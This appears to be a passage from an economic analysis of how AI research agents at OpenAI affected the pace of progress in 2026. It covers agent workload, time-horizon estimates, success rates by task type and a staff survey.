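Agent work grew much faster. iXBT reports that it rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous work. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices.

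Yet OpenAI's best models were improving only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's longer trend, at 16.4 points a year against 14. The periods overlap and don't match those for agent use, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Some of the agents' work would also affect only models that OpenAI hadn't finished. Still, the pace of progress had risen far less than the 11-fold increase in agent work.

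Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google gives about nine minutes. Time horizons converted from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

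The choice of 80% makes a big difference. Applying METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates, with 3 hours and 6 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives roughly:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trends, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The slow progress Naam describes and the fast progress on benchmarks can therefore both be real. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, perhaps because real requests are often vague and tools break. However, the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the table, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the models improved.

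### Where the extra work went

The agents' uneven ability explains part of the gap between work done and progress made. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of attempts to launch a training run and 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. If a project needs all of these, the weaker steps delay it while the agents' output on the others accumulates.

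Building environments for training and testing models was also near the bottom, at 29%. This is an important exception for the argument about human data because these environments are one of the main substitutes for human examples. If agents can't build them reliably, a company still depends on people for much of its new training data, however many copies it runs.

People also still choose most of what to try. OpenAI's specialists told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, although one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher thought people still had better judgement about which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

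A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff suggests that agents are less valuable than the amount of work they do would imply. To keep their agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computation. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as good as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's value by about 1.7. Anthropic's polls gave a 12-fold gain, and this gap leaves the parallelization exponent λ almost unconstrained. For a company whose progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7, λ is about 0.2 if research labour grew 12-fold and about 1 if it grew only 1.7-fold.

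The amount of code written can be an especially misleading sign of progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that it can rise greatly without an equal rise in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and projects need it in fixed proportion to other work, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects. Any code beyond that would be going into tests of less promising ideas, which researchers now have time to try because code is so quick to write.

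Software developers outside AI research seem to have had a similar experience. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. By Amdahl's formula, making coding 2.8 times as fast would speed up releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work and everything else took as long as before. Testing, review and decisions about what to build could make up the rest of the work. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads suggests that adoption is also limited by users' time and attention, which extra copies of a model don't increase.
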